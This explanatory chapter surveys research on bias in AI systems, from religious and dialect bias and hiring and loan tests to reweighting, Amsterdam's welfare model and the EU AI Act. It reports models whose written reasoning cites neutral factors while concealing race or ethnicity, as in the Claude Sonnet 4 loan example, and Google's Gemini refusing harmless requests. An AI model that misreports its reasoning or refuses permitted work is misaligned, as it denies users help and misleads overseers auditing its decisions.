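GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT are now very old models, and good evidence about their successors is harder to find. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), a paper about AI-generated financial advice, describes research on religious bias as scant. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026), which tests how models answer everyday ethical questions, cites a recent paper titled "Religious bias in LLMs is significantly understudied". Among the studies that found language models linking Islam disproportionately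 with violence and terrorism, the financial advice paper lists two from 2025, by Abrar and colleagues and by Chua and colleagues. The problem therefore did not end with ChatGPT's first version, but those studies came too early to cover the models of 2026.

The broadest recent test asked about conversion instead of violence. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, told 20 models that the user had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. They covered every ordered pair of 14 religious groups, including atheists and agnostics, which made 182 questions for each model. Another model then rated each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). Its ratings agreed well with those of six people on a sample of 28 answers. For each religion, the researchers calculated

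preference = average rating for joining − average rating for leaving

A score of zero means the models encouraged people to join the religion as much as to leave it. Sunni and Shia Islam both scored close to zero on average, as did Judaism, Hinduism and Buddhism. The models favoured Catholics, Sikhs and Bahá'ís, and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics.

This is mildly encouraging for Muslims, since a model that associated Islam mainly with terrorism would presumably discourage people from joining it. But averages can hide opposite biases. Buddhism also averaged near zero, although some models strongly favoured it and others strongly disfavoured it. A model can also respond politely to someone who is considering Islam and still include a bomb in a story about a man called Ayman.

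Israelsen and colleagues found that differences between models, including differences in how they treated particular religions, accounted for more than a third of the variation in the ratings. They doubted that pretraining text alone could produce such different patterns and suspected post-training. Their suspicion is reasonable because the large developers all train on huge amounts of web text, but most don't publish their pretraining data, so the mixtures may differ more than outsiders assume. The researchers also pointed out that not every asymmetry is a bias, because some religions demand more of converts than others and some don't seek them at all.

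Repeating the original test on the leading models would cost little, but 100 completions would no longer be enough. Suppose a current model wrote violent completions for 1% of prompts about Muslims and 0.3% of prompts about Christians, which is still more than a threefold difference. In 100 completions about Muslims, the most likely result would be one violent story or none. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 2,000 completions per group, and someone would have to read the violent ones to see who did what to whom.

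## How later training changes learned stereotypes

After OpenAI retrained GPT-3 on people's ratings, prompts that mentioned Muslims rarely led to violent stories, but prompts with common Muslim names still did so more often. Post-training often stops a model from stating a stereotype while the association behind it still affects other answers. It may also overcorrect. In tests of hiring decisions, several commercial models from 2024 and 2025 slightly favoured women and Black applicants, the opposite of what the stereotypes in web text would suggest.

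### Example answers, ratings and optimisation

Post-training usually starts with people writing good replies to sample requests. The model learns to predict those replies word by word, as it learned to predict web pages.

Next come ratings. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Some developers use another AI model as the rater and give it written principles to apply. Nobody could rate every answer a model might write, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, *r*, such that

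chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>*r*<sub>B</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub></sup>)

In the last stage, optimisation, the assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour, so that it doesn't drift into nonsense that happens to score well. If the optimisation works perfectly, then for any two answers to the same request

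new odds of A over B = old odds × e<sup>(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)/β</sup>

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The old odds come largely from pretraining, and the ratings only multiply them. Here are two invented requests, with β at 1:

| Request | Before | Difference in reward | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What are people from that country like?" | 60% insult, 40% fair answer | 4 points for the fair answer | 3% insult, 97% fair answer |
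| "Should Ben or Julia lead the management workshop?" | 80% Ben, 20% Julia | None | 80% Ben, 20% Julia |

Any rater would mark down the insult. But "Ben" and "Julia" are both good answers to the second question. A rater would have to compare many answers to notice that the model picks Ben four times out of five, so ratings of single conversations don't correct the pattern.

Real post-training doesn't follow the formula exactly, because a model also applies what it learned from one request to others. This can reduce a bias that nobody rated, or change an answer more than anyone intended. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with words such as "We are". Nearly all the pretrained models favoured their own group and disparaged outsiders, but only some of the post-trained ones did.

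### Judgements of African American English

A rater is much more likely to notice an insult to Black people than a slightly harsher judgement of someone who writes "I be so happy" instead of "I am so happy". "I be so happy" is African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved people in the United States. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) reports a matched-pair test of how the dialect affects 12 models' judgements. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each with a translation into standard American English, and put them into prompts that did not mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be". They then compared the probabilities that the models gave to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent".

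The adjectives came from a series of studies, starting in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. The models' strongest associations with the dialect were more negative than the stereotypes about African Americans in any of those studies. When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, the associations were much more positive. They also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human ratings. These are the average favourability scores of the top adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2:

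| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first row shows a large improvement, while the change in the second could easily be due to chance. According to the paper's abstract, training on human preferences "exacerbate[s] the discrepancy" between open and hidden stereotypes. The gap did grow, but because the open stereotypes improved, not because the judgements of dialect got worse. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, since OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models.

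When Hofmann and colleagues then had the models make decisions, the models matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 22.8% of those who used standard English. No court would decide a case this way, and most of the 12 models were small and old even in 2024, so the percentages don't predict real verdicts. But the gaps show that dialect alone can affect a model's decision. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that the bias was not simply against any departure from standard English.

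The researchers trace this bias to the training data. Web text contains both open racism and subtler material, such as parodies of Black speech. Developers filter out open racism and raters mark it down, but common collections of ratings contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. The researchers did not test this explanation by retraining a model. The ratings may even make the bias worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research in which reward models often scored texts lower when they were closer to African American English.

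Newer models still show the bias, though not always in the same pattern. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series on the same 2,019 tweet pairs. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. They rated the African American English versions more negatively, and the gap widened when they rated both versions side by side, as recruiting software might when ranking candidates.

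The gap also tended to grow when the prompt named the dialect, which Kondapally and colleagues present as contrary to the earlier result. The two findings may be compatible, because naming a dialect is different from asking about African Americans. But *Aligning to What?* (2025) reports that all of its models had unfavourable associations with African Americans even when the prompt named them, so post-training doesn't reliably fix even the open stereotype. The new ratings describe the tweet, not its author, so a low score for sophistication may partly reflect informal writing rather than a stereotype.

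Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This narrowed the gap on several traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement didn't hold consistently in side-by-side comparisons. Training that targets a hidden bias can therefore reduce it, at least in part, but ordinary post-training doesn't target it.

### Models that pass the direct test

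Developers often test for bias with the Bias Benchmark for QA. A question might mention a Black and a white unemployed person and ask which of them didn't work hard enough to keep their job. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported scores on this benchmark in their system cards, which describe their tests of new models. A high score shows that a model avoids guessing when a question openly invites prejudice, but it gives little evidence of how the model handles other questions.

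GPT-4 gave the right answer to 98% of the benchmark's ambiguous questions when Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested it. They then gave GPT-4 and seven other post-trained models a less direct task. A prompt lists words such as "wedding" and "office" in random order and asks the model to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. The score is

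bias = share of Julia's words that concern the home + share of Ben's words that concern work − 1

A score of 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype, 0 means balance, and −1 means every pairing goes against it. In one example, GPT-4 gave five of seven sciences to boys and five of seven humanities subjects to girls, for a score of 0.43. In another, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. Across the eight models, the researchers found significant bias on 19 of 21 topics. Most of it followed familiar stereotypes, though the bias on sexual orientation favoured gay people.

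In the second task, which tested decisions, the model wrote short profiles of two people and then assigned each a role. GPT-4 more often suggested the Black candidate for a secretary's job and the white candidate for an executive's. The bias was weaker than in the word lists, and weaker still when the model judged one person at a time. When asked whether female students should study science, GPT-4 answered yes about 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities.

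Bai and colleagues also report that a one-point rise in the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. This link is less convincing because they measured it with both tasks in a single prompt, so GPT-4 may have chosen roles to match the word list it had just written.

Critics doubt that the word task measures prejudice. *Could you be wrong* (2025) argues that ChatGPT reads the instruction as a request for stereotypical pairings. This is plausible, because the prompt gives no other reason to pair "wedding" with one name rather than the other. A person who rejected the stereotype might fill in the list the same way. Psychologists have a similar dispute about the Implicit Association Test, the reaction-time test that inspired the task. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) explains that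 many now think the test reflects associations people have picked up from their surroundings, not necessarily attitudes they hold. The word lists are good evidence that the associations survive post-training, but only the decisions show that these associations could disadvantage anyone.

Apsel and Jones repeated the word task on newer models, with and without reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. They used the 15 topics on which the original study had found consistent bias and ran each 50 times. These are the average scores:

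| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The bias was therefore still present in 2025, but reasoning greatly reduced it in two of the four rows. The OpenAI row is weaker evidence than the Claude row, because GPT-4.1 and o3 are separate models and may differ in more than reasoning. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used the same method on seven models. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most cases they paired negative words with "transgender".

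Reasoning did not weaken associations unrelated to social groups, such as the unpleasant overtones of the word "cause", so the models seem to have recognised the stereotypes and avoided them, as post-training might have taught them to. Reasoning helped least with skin tone, perhaps because "dark" and "light" have everyday meanings that don't suggest race. Similarly, *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that in ambiguous contexts, post-trained models were less likely to represent race in their early layers than models without post-training, and their word associations were more biased. A model that doesn't recognise that a question is about race may not apply what it learned about avoiding racism.

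### Hiring decisions that favour women and Black applicants

In hiring tests, post-trained models have mostly favored the groups that usually face discrimination. One might expect the opposite, since raters can't easily see a hidden preference. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender. The gaps between groups were minimal when short prompts told the models not to discriminate.

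The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They kept the instructions against discrimination, but interview rates now differed by up to 12% between groups. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. This happened with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as well as several open models.

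Removing names didn't solve the problem. The models' decisions also changed when an anonymous résumé listed an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, instead of one at Georgetown or Emory. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding reasons for these decisions.

For the open models, Karvonen and Marks could edit the internal activations. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people. The difference between the averages gave a direction, *u*, along which the model represented race, and they calculated the midpoint, *b*, between the two groups on it. During each hiring decision they then applied

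edited activation = activation − (position along *u* − *b*) × *u*

which places every candidate at the midpoint. They did the same for gender. The gaps usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%, at little cost to the models' general ability. Because the directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios, this is strong evidence that the models' representations of race and gender caused the gaps. An employer who rents a commercial model can't make this edit, since it requires access to the model's internals.

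### A wider search for hidden preferences

Karvonen and Marks had chosen in advance which biases to look for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search. For each task, one language model read 30 sample applications and suggested features that might affect a decision. A second wrote two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without. A third checked whether the versions also differed in other ways that mattered. They did for 42% of the suggested features, so the researchers dropped those.

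Seven models then decided on the matched pairs: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast and two sizes of Gemma 3. There were 1,336 résumés for a software job, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications, the last two sets artificial. The size of an effect is

effect = share accepted with the feature − share accepted without it

The researchers counted an effect as a hidden bias if it passed a strict test for chance and the model's reasoning cited the feature in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. They found 52 hidden biases, with an average size of 3.4 percentage points. These are the results for gender and for race or ethnicity:

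| Task | Favoured women | Favoured Black or other minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 models, by 2.8–5.1 points | 5 models, by 2.7–5.1 points |
| Loans | 5 models, by 1.5–2.8 points | 2 models, by 2.0–6.0 points |
| University admissions | 3 models, by 2.6–6.0 points | 4 models, by 2.6–5.8 points |

No hidden bias favoured men or white applicants. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was also 3.7 percentage points higher when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Some effects were unrelated to gender, race or religion. Both Gemma models, for instance, favoured loan applications written in formal language.

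A model's reasoning can hide a preference, as one pair of loan applications shows. Both came from a janitor called Andre Thompson with an implausible income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it as possible fraud. When it described him as African American, Claude approved the loan and called the same figure a "strong income level". Claude mentioned ethnicity in only 1.7% of the responses where this kind of change altered its decision.

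The study can't show that models usually leave such factors unmentioned, because it deliberately excluded the ones they mentioned often. In one hiring test, signs of good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, but the model cited them in 79% of its responses, so this much larger effect was excluded. Grok had few hidden biases partly because it discusses demographics so openly, though a model that does this can still be biased. In its ordinary reasoning about admissions, Grok discussed race in 67.5% of responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

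About a third of the effects have 95% margins of error that include zero. This is less worrying than it sounds, because Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the margins with a method for two separate groups, which ignores the added precision of comparing matched pairs. Their main test did use the pairing. Their description of the effects as lower bounds is harder to accept. They stopped many tests as soon as the evidence was strong, which tends to overstate effects because chance may have made them look large at that point.

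A three-point effect changes the outcome for about 30 in every 1,000 applicants. That is small compared with the disparities in the health-care and tax cases, but a single model can process applications for thousands of employers and introduce the same bias at each one.

### Muslim loan applicants

Arcuschin and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, from the generation of models that wrote more violent stories about people with Muslim names. They asked it to decide on loans instead:

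| Comparison | Cue | Difference in approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim v Jewish | Stated religion | 5.7 points for Muslims |
| Muslim v Buddhist | Stated religion | 4.2 points for Muslims |
| Muslim v Christian | Names | 3.5 points for Muslims |
| Muslim v Hindu | Names | 3.0 points for Muslims |
| Muslim v Buddhist | Names | 3.2 points for Buddhists |

In a separate test of the same model, applicants who said they were Muslim had a 3.2-point advantage over those who said they were Christian. Muslims did worse only in the comparison with Buddhist names.

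This doesn't refute the earlier research on stories, which showed a real representational harm. The allocative harm one might have expected did not appear in this test, perhaps because a link between Muslims and terrorism has little bearing on whether someone will repay a loan, or because OpenAI trained the model to be careful about lending. A model that writes violent stories about Muslims won't necessarily turn down Muslim customers.

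### Why the measurements disagree

Small open models kept their stereotypes almost unchanged through ordinary post-training, according to Yahia and colleagues, yet larger commercial models now lean in the opposite direction in hiring and loan tests. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of sentences, whereas the hiring and loan tests counted acceptances. In terms of the formula, an assistant can keep its old odds for a sentence about lazy Italians, which it would never write for a user, while having strong new incentives when it judges an applicant whose race or sex is visible.

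The models also differ. Large companies put far more work into post-training than the makers of a small research model, and they have more reason to fear bad publicity about racist hiring software. Even so, both patterns can exist in one model. The OLMo assistants described more people as women in every field but kept the old differences between occupations. Gemma 3 12B favoured African American names in hiring by 3.3 points, and in the loan test it marked down casual writing by the same amount. Casual writing is not the same as African American English, but a model with both biases could favour a Black applicant because of their name and still mark them down for writing casually.

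Running both kinds of test on the same model before and after post-training would best settle the question. Outsiders can't do this with most commercial models, because the companies release only the finished assistants. The results also go out of date quickly. The newest models in these studies date from 2025, and companies have since replaced them.

### What a reversal means for the proverb

If web text links Black names with crime and low-status work, "garbage in, garbage out" implies that a model trained on it will penalise Black applicants. In the hiring tests, models favoured them instead. The proverb doesn't help predict the direction of a model's bias, because it can explain either result. The example answers and ratings used in later training are also data, and they may have introduced the bias in favour of Black applicants.

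The obvious explanation is overcorrection in post-training, which Arcuschin and colleagues mention only as a hypothesis. The pretraining text may also have contributed, since it includes employers' statements about wanting a diverse workforce. That might help explain why descriptions of company culture brought out the gaps in the earlier hiring study.

An employer or a legislature could reasonably choose to give a small advantage to groups that face discrimination elsewhere, if it did so openly and the law allowed it. But here no employer chose the policy, the prompts in the first hiring study included instructions against it, and the models gave other reasons for their decisions. An auditor who checked only whether women and Black applicants did worse would have reported no problem.

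### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini assistant found that its new image generator added racial diversity where it made no sense. Requests for German soldiers from 1943 produced Black and Asian people in Nazi-style uniforms, and requests for America's founding fathers produced people who were not white. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. The company confirmed that a correction for bias had caused the problem.

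Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, said the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google did not say whether "tuned" meant further training or instructions that its software added to users' prompts, so the episode may not be an example of post-training.

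The aim was reasonable, since an image generator can otherwise draw almost all engineers as men. Variety is a sensible default when a request leaves the person's sex and race open, as a request for an engineer does, but a request for a German soldier in 1943 largely determines both. Google had corrected the proportions without making the system distinguish between the two kinds of request. The company began to restore the system's ability to generate pictures of people that August, about six months later.

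## Correcting the training data

Developers can try to remove a bias by correcting the training data. Changing the label worked for the health-care algorithm because the label was the problem. Other repairs add people to the data, give some records more weight, or delete offensive text. Each has helped in some tests, but they can be expensive or reduce privacy or accuracy, and a repair that works on old records can fail when the model is applied to new people.

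### Collecting photos with consent

When training data includes too few people from some group, the natural remedy is to add more examples of them. The cheap way to get photos is to copy them from the web without asking anyone. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, compared 27 collections of pictures of people and found that most had been gathered this way and only four mentioned consent.

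Xiang's team at Sony built an alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). It has 10,318 photos of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Everyone pictured gave consent and can withdraw their photos later without returning their payment. About 45% of the photos come from Africa, compared with an estimated 3% in COCO, a widely used older collection.

FHIBE is for testing models, not training them, so it can't remove the biases it reveals. Sony's researchers used it to test existing models on eight tasks, such as finding faces or outlining bodies. The models more often performed worst on groups of people who were older, had darker skin or had African ancestry. But the pattern varied, and one face detector did best on a group of women with African ancestry and worst on a group of men with European ancestry.

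Detailed labels can also point to a better fix than collecting more photos of faces. Models that check whether two photos show the same person were less accurate for people who use "she", and the researchers traced this to greater variation in hairstyles. A developer could therefore train the model to handle different hairstyles. The hairstyle explanation rests on statistical associations, so confirming it would require retraining a model.

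In another test, software that detects people did better on people with darker skin in FHIBE but on people with lighter skin in FACET, an older benchmark. One detector's gap in FHIBE was no longer significant among photos showing most of the body. A developer who relied on either benchmark alone might have collected more photos of the wrong group.

Collecting photos this way was expensive. Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 photos and kept just over a third of them. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform cost roughly another $450,000. The total was about $74 for each photo kept, not counting the salaries of the 25 people who worked on the set at least part-time. Even without those fixed costs, a finished set of a million photos would cost about $30 million at the same rate.

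Paying people properly may also have encouraged fraud. The companies that recruited participants offered more for groups that were hard to find, such as older people, which gave others a reason to submit pictures of someone else. Sony removed 3,848 photos that it suspected were fraudulent in this way. The removed photos showed older and lighter-skinned people more often than the remaining ones did, so removing them changed the demographic mix that the higher payments were meant to achieve.

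Collecting data on minorities also reduces their privacy. Xiang and colleagues warn that it can worsen the "hypervisibility" of some marginalised groups. For example, a face-recognition system that works better on a minority also makes its members easier to track. Sony recorded pronouns instead of gender identity and did not release individual data on disability, pregnancy, height or weight. But dividing the photos by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, with a median of nine photos each. People in such small groups are easier to identify, and nine photos are too few to measure an error rate reliably.

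### Giving some records more weight

Reweighting uses the records a developer already has, but weights them so that a label is no longer more common in one group than in another. Each record gets

weight = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group, label)

Here P(group) is the group's share of all records, P(label) is the label's share, and P(group, label) is the share with both. Multiplying the first two gives the share we would expect to have both if the group and the label were unrelated.

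Suppose an employer hired 40 of the 60 men and 10 of the 40 women in its records. Half of all applicants got a job, so the weight for hired women is 0.4 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 2.

| | Actual number | Number expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Rejected men | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Hired women | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Rejected women | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |

Reweighting changes the hiring rate from 67% to 50% for men (30 out of 60) and from 25% to 50% for women (20 out of 40). Training then multiplies the model's error on each record by that record's weight.

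The ten hired women now count as 20, so any oddity in one of their records has twice the influence. Statisticians estimate this loss with

effective number of records = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

which gives about 83 here. The employer still has 100 records, but they pin down an average only about as well as 83 equally weighted ones would.

Reweighting also leaves every label unchanged. A woman whom a prejudiced manager rejected is still labeled a bad candidate, though her record counts for less. The method removes the whole difference between the groups, which is reasonable if prejudice caused it but makes the data less accurate if the difference is real. Equal rates in the weighted data don't guarantee equal rates in the model's decisions, particularly when new applicants differ from those in the data.

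### Amsterdam's welfare model

The city of Amsterdam tried reweighting on Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. An investigator could ask for an applicant's bank statements or visit their home, so a mistaken flag could do harm. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age.

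The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives several measures of how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
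| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model produced worse results for non-Dutch applicants on three of the four measures, but its flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That share was almost twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for people with a Western one.

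Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women, whereas the model was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch people and men. The model therefore did not share the bias of the caseworkers whose cases it was trained on, contrary to what "garbage in, garbage out" would suggest. This may be because caseworkers sent Dutch applicants for investigation on weaker suspicion. More of those investigations would then have found nothing, making Dutch applicants look safer in the records. Neither the city nor the journalists tested this explanation.

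The city's data scientists then reweighted the data by nationality. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and they did the reverse among the rest. The formula weights applications this way when a larger share of non-Western applicants than Western ones deserved investigation.

On the old applications, the repair worked: Western and non-Western applicants were wrongly flagged at almost the same rate. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. So did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to fix.

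In the summer of 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all new applications for about three months. This time it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations but was not much better at finding applications that deserved one. In November the city announced it was giving up on the project.

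The extra investigations probably arose because the model greatly overestimated how many people needed investigating. More than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would have fixed this. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected, the new applicants may have differed from the old ones, or chance may have played a part in such a short pilot. The city could no longer compare the model with its caseworkers, because the model had replaced them in the initial screening.

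In March 2022, before the first bias results came in, a council of benefit recipients and advocates had asked Amsterdam to stop the experiment. It argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Reweighting the training data could not have addressed that objection. Amsterdam eventually withdrew its system, as Twitter did with its cropping model, though the city had not planned to.

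### Deleting offensive text

A crude filter meant to keep a language model from learning insults can exclude the people it should protect. When Google's researchers compiled the C4 dataset of web text, they dropped every page that contained a word on a list of obscene and sexual terms. Dodge and colleagues found that this blocklist disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. It discarded 42% of the documents that software classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6% of those classified as white-aligned English.

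The blocklist was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of the removed pages that contained the word "gay" and judged about a third of them to be neither offensive nor sexual. The blocklist made the text cleaner but created a new case of under-representation. A model trained on C4 would have had fewer examples from which to learn how gay people write about their own lives, or how to respond to someone who writes in African American English.

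A classifier that scores whole sentences is less crude than a word list, but it can learn the prejudices in its labels, as Sap and colleagues showed with hate-speech detectors. Deleting toxic sentences still helped in Trhlik and colleagues' small model, but other filters have had mixed effects on stereotypes.

### When toxic text helps

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should sometimes leave toxic text in the training data. It cites a 2023 study by Longpre and others in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering most kinds of questions. It also proposes that a model trained on more toxic text is easier to correct later.

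The proposed mechanism starts with the way a network stores concepts. It represents many of them as directions in its internal activations, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure this with

entanglement of a concept = its largest overlap with any other concept

where the overlap is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line. If toxicity is rare in the training text, the model may store it in nearly the same direction as something harmless, and suppressing one then damages the other. More toxic examples could give toxicity a more distinct direction that developers can suppress on its own. In a tiny artificial network, a rare pattern did become less entangled as the researchers added examples of it.

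Researchers trained versions of OLMo with a billion parameters. All were trained on the same amount of text from C4, and some were also trained on posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. When 4chan made up a quarter of the training text, simple classifiers detected toxicity from the model's activations about one percentage point more accurately on average than with C4 alone.

The researchers also tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts the activations away from the toxic direction while the model writes. These are the toxicity scores on one test, from 0 to 100:

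| Correction | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without any correction, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the C4 model, which was trained without it. With every correction, the 4chan model was less toxic, though the difference was small when the correction used example answers. Strong steering also made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the 4chan model. But medium steering reduced the 4chan model's toxicity to 8.2 and harmed its predictions slightly less than strong steering harmed the C4 model's, so its advantage didn't come simply from stronger correction.

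Trhlik and colleagues' finding is compatible with this, because they tested a model without any later correction. A developer who releases an uncorrected model would do better to filter out toxic text, while one who plans to correct the model might do better to keep some of it. The correction then has to stay in place, because anyone who switches off the steering gets the more toxic model.

Li and colleagues overstate their result when they call it a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text. They tested one small size of model, trained each version only twice and took all the toxic text from one forum. With steering, the toxicity of the outputs was lowest at 10% toxic text and rose as they added more, and they say developers would have to find the best share by experiment. They also used an automated tool to rate the outputs for toxicity, not stereotypes, so a model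 that politely recommended Ben over Julia for every management job could score close to zero.

### Describing the data

Documentation can help people avoid using a dataset for the wrong purpose, although it doesn't change the data. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like those manufacturers supply with electronic components. The datasheet answers standard questions about why the dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected the data and what others should use it for. The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) starts with the dataset's purpose, which is to evaluate how fair and robust computer-vision systems are.

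A datasheet for the gaze records behind Twitter's cropping model could have shown outsiders which pictures people had looked at and who those people were. For many datasets, even basic facts are hard to find. In the comparison of 27 image collections, two of those that mentioned consent gave no details of how their makers had obtained it, and only one collection came with information about its costs. These gaps suggest that documentation is patchy, but they don't measure how many developers write or read datasheets.

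Amsterdam documented its model unusually well, and outsiders know how the repair failed mainly because the city was so open. But when the city repeated parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not recreate its original split between training and test data. Documentation can also become outdated. In September 2025, two years after the pilot, *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, listed the model as out of use. It still stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

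### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this work for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and welfare. *Article 10* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) currently requires training and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and take appropriate measures against those biases.

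Article 10 also requires developers to consider what their data are supposed to measure, which should prompt them to ask whether cost is a good stand-in for illness. They must pay particular attention to systems whose outputs affect their future inputs, as in predictive policing. But the article sets no numerical threshold for how representative the data must be and doesn't specify which measure of fairness to use, so Amsterdam would still have to choose between the four measures itself.

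Checking for racial bias usually requires data on race, which European privacy law restricts. The EU's AI Act originally let only developers of high-risk systems use such sensitive data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI. According to the National Law Review, these data may be used only when strictly necessary, as the EU's data-protection bodies had recommended in January 2026.

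Developers may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They must protect the sensitive data, limit their reuse, keep them from other parties and record why they were needed. They must also delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects privacy, but a different bias can appear later, as it did when Amsterdam piloted a model it thought it had corrected. A developer who had already deleted the data would have to collect them again to notice such a change.

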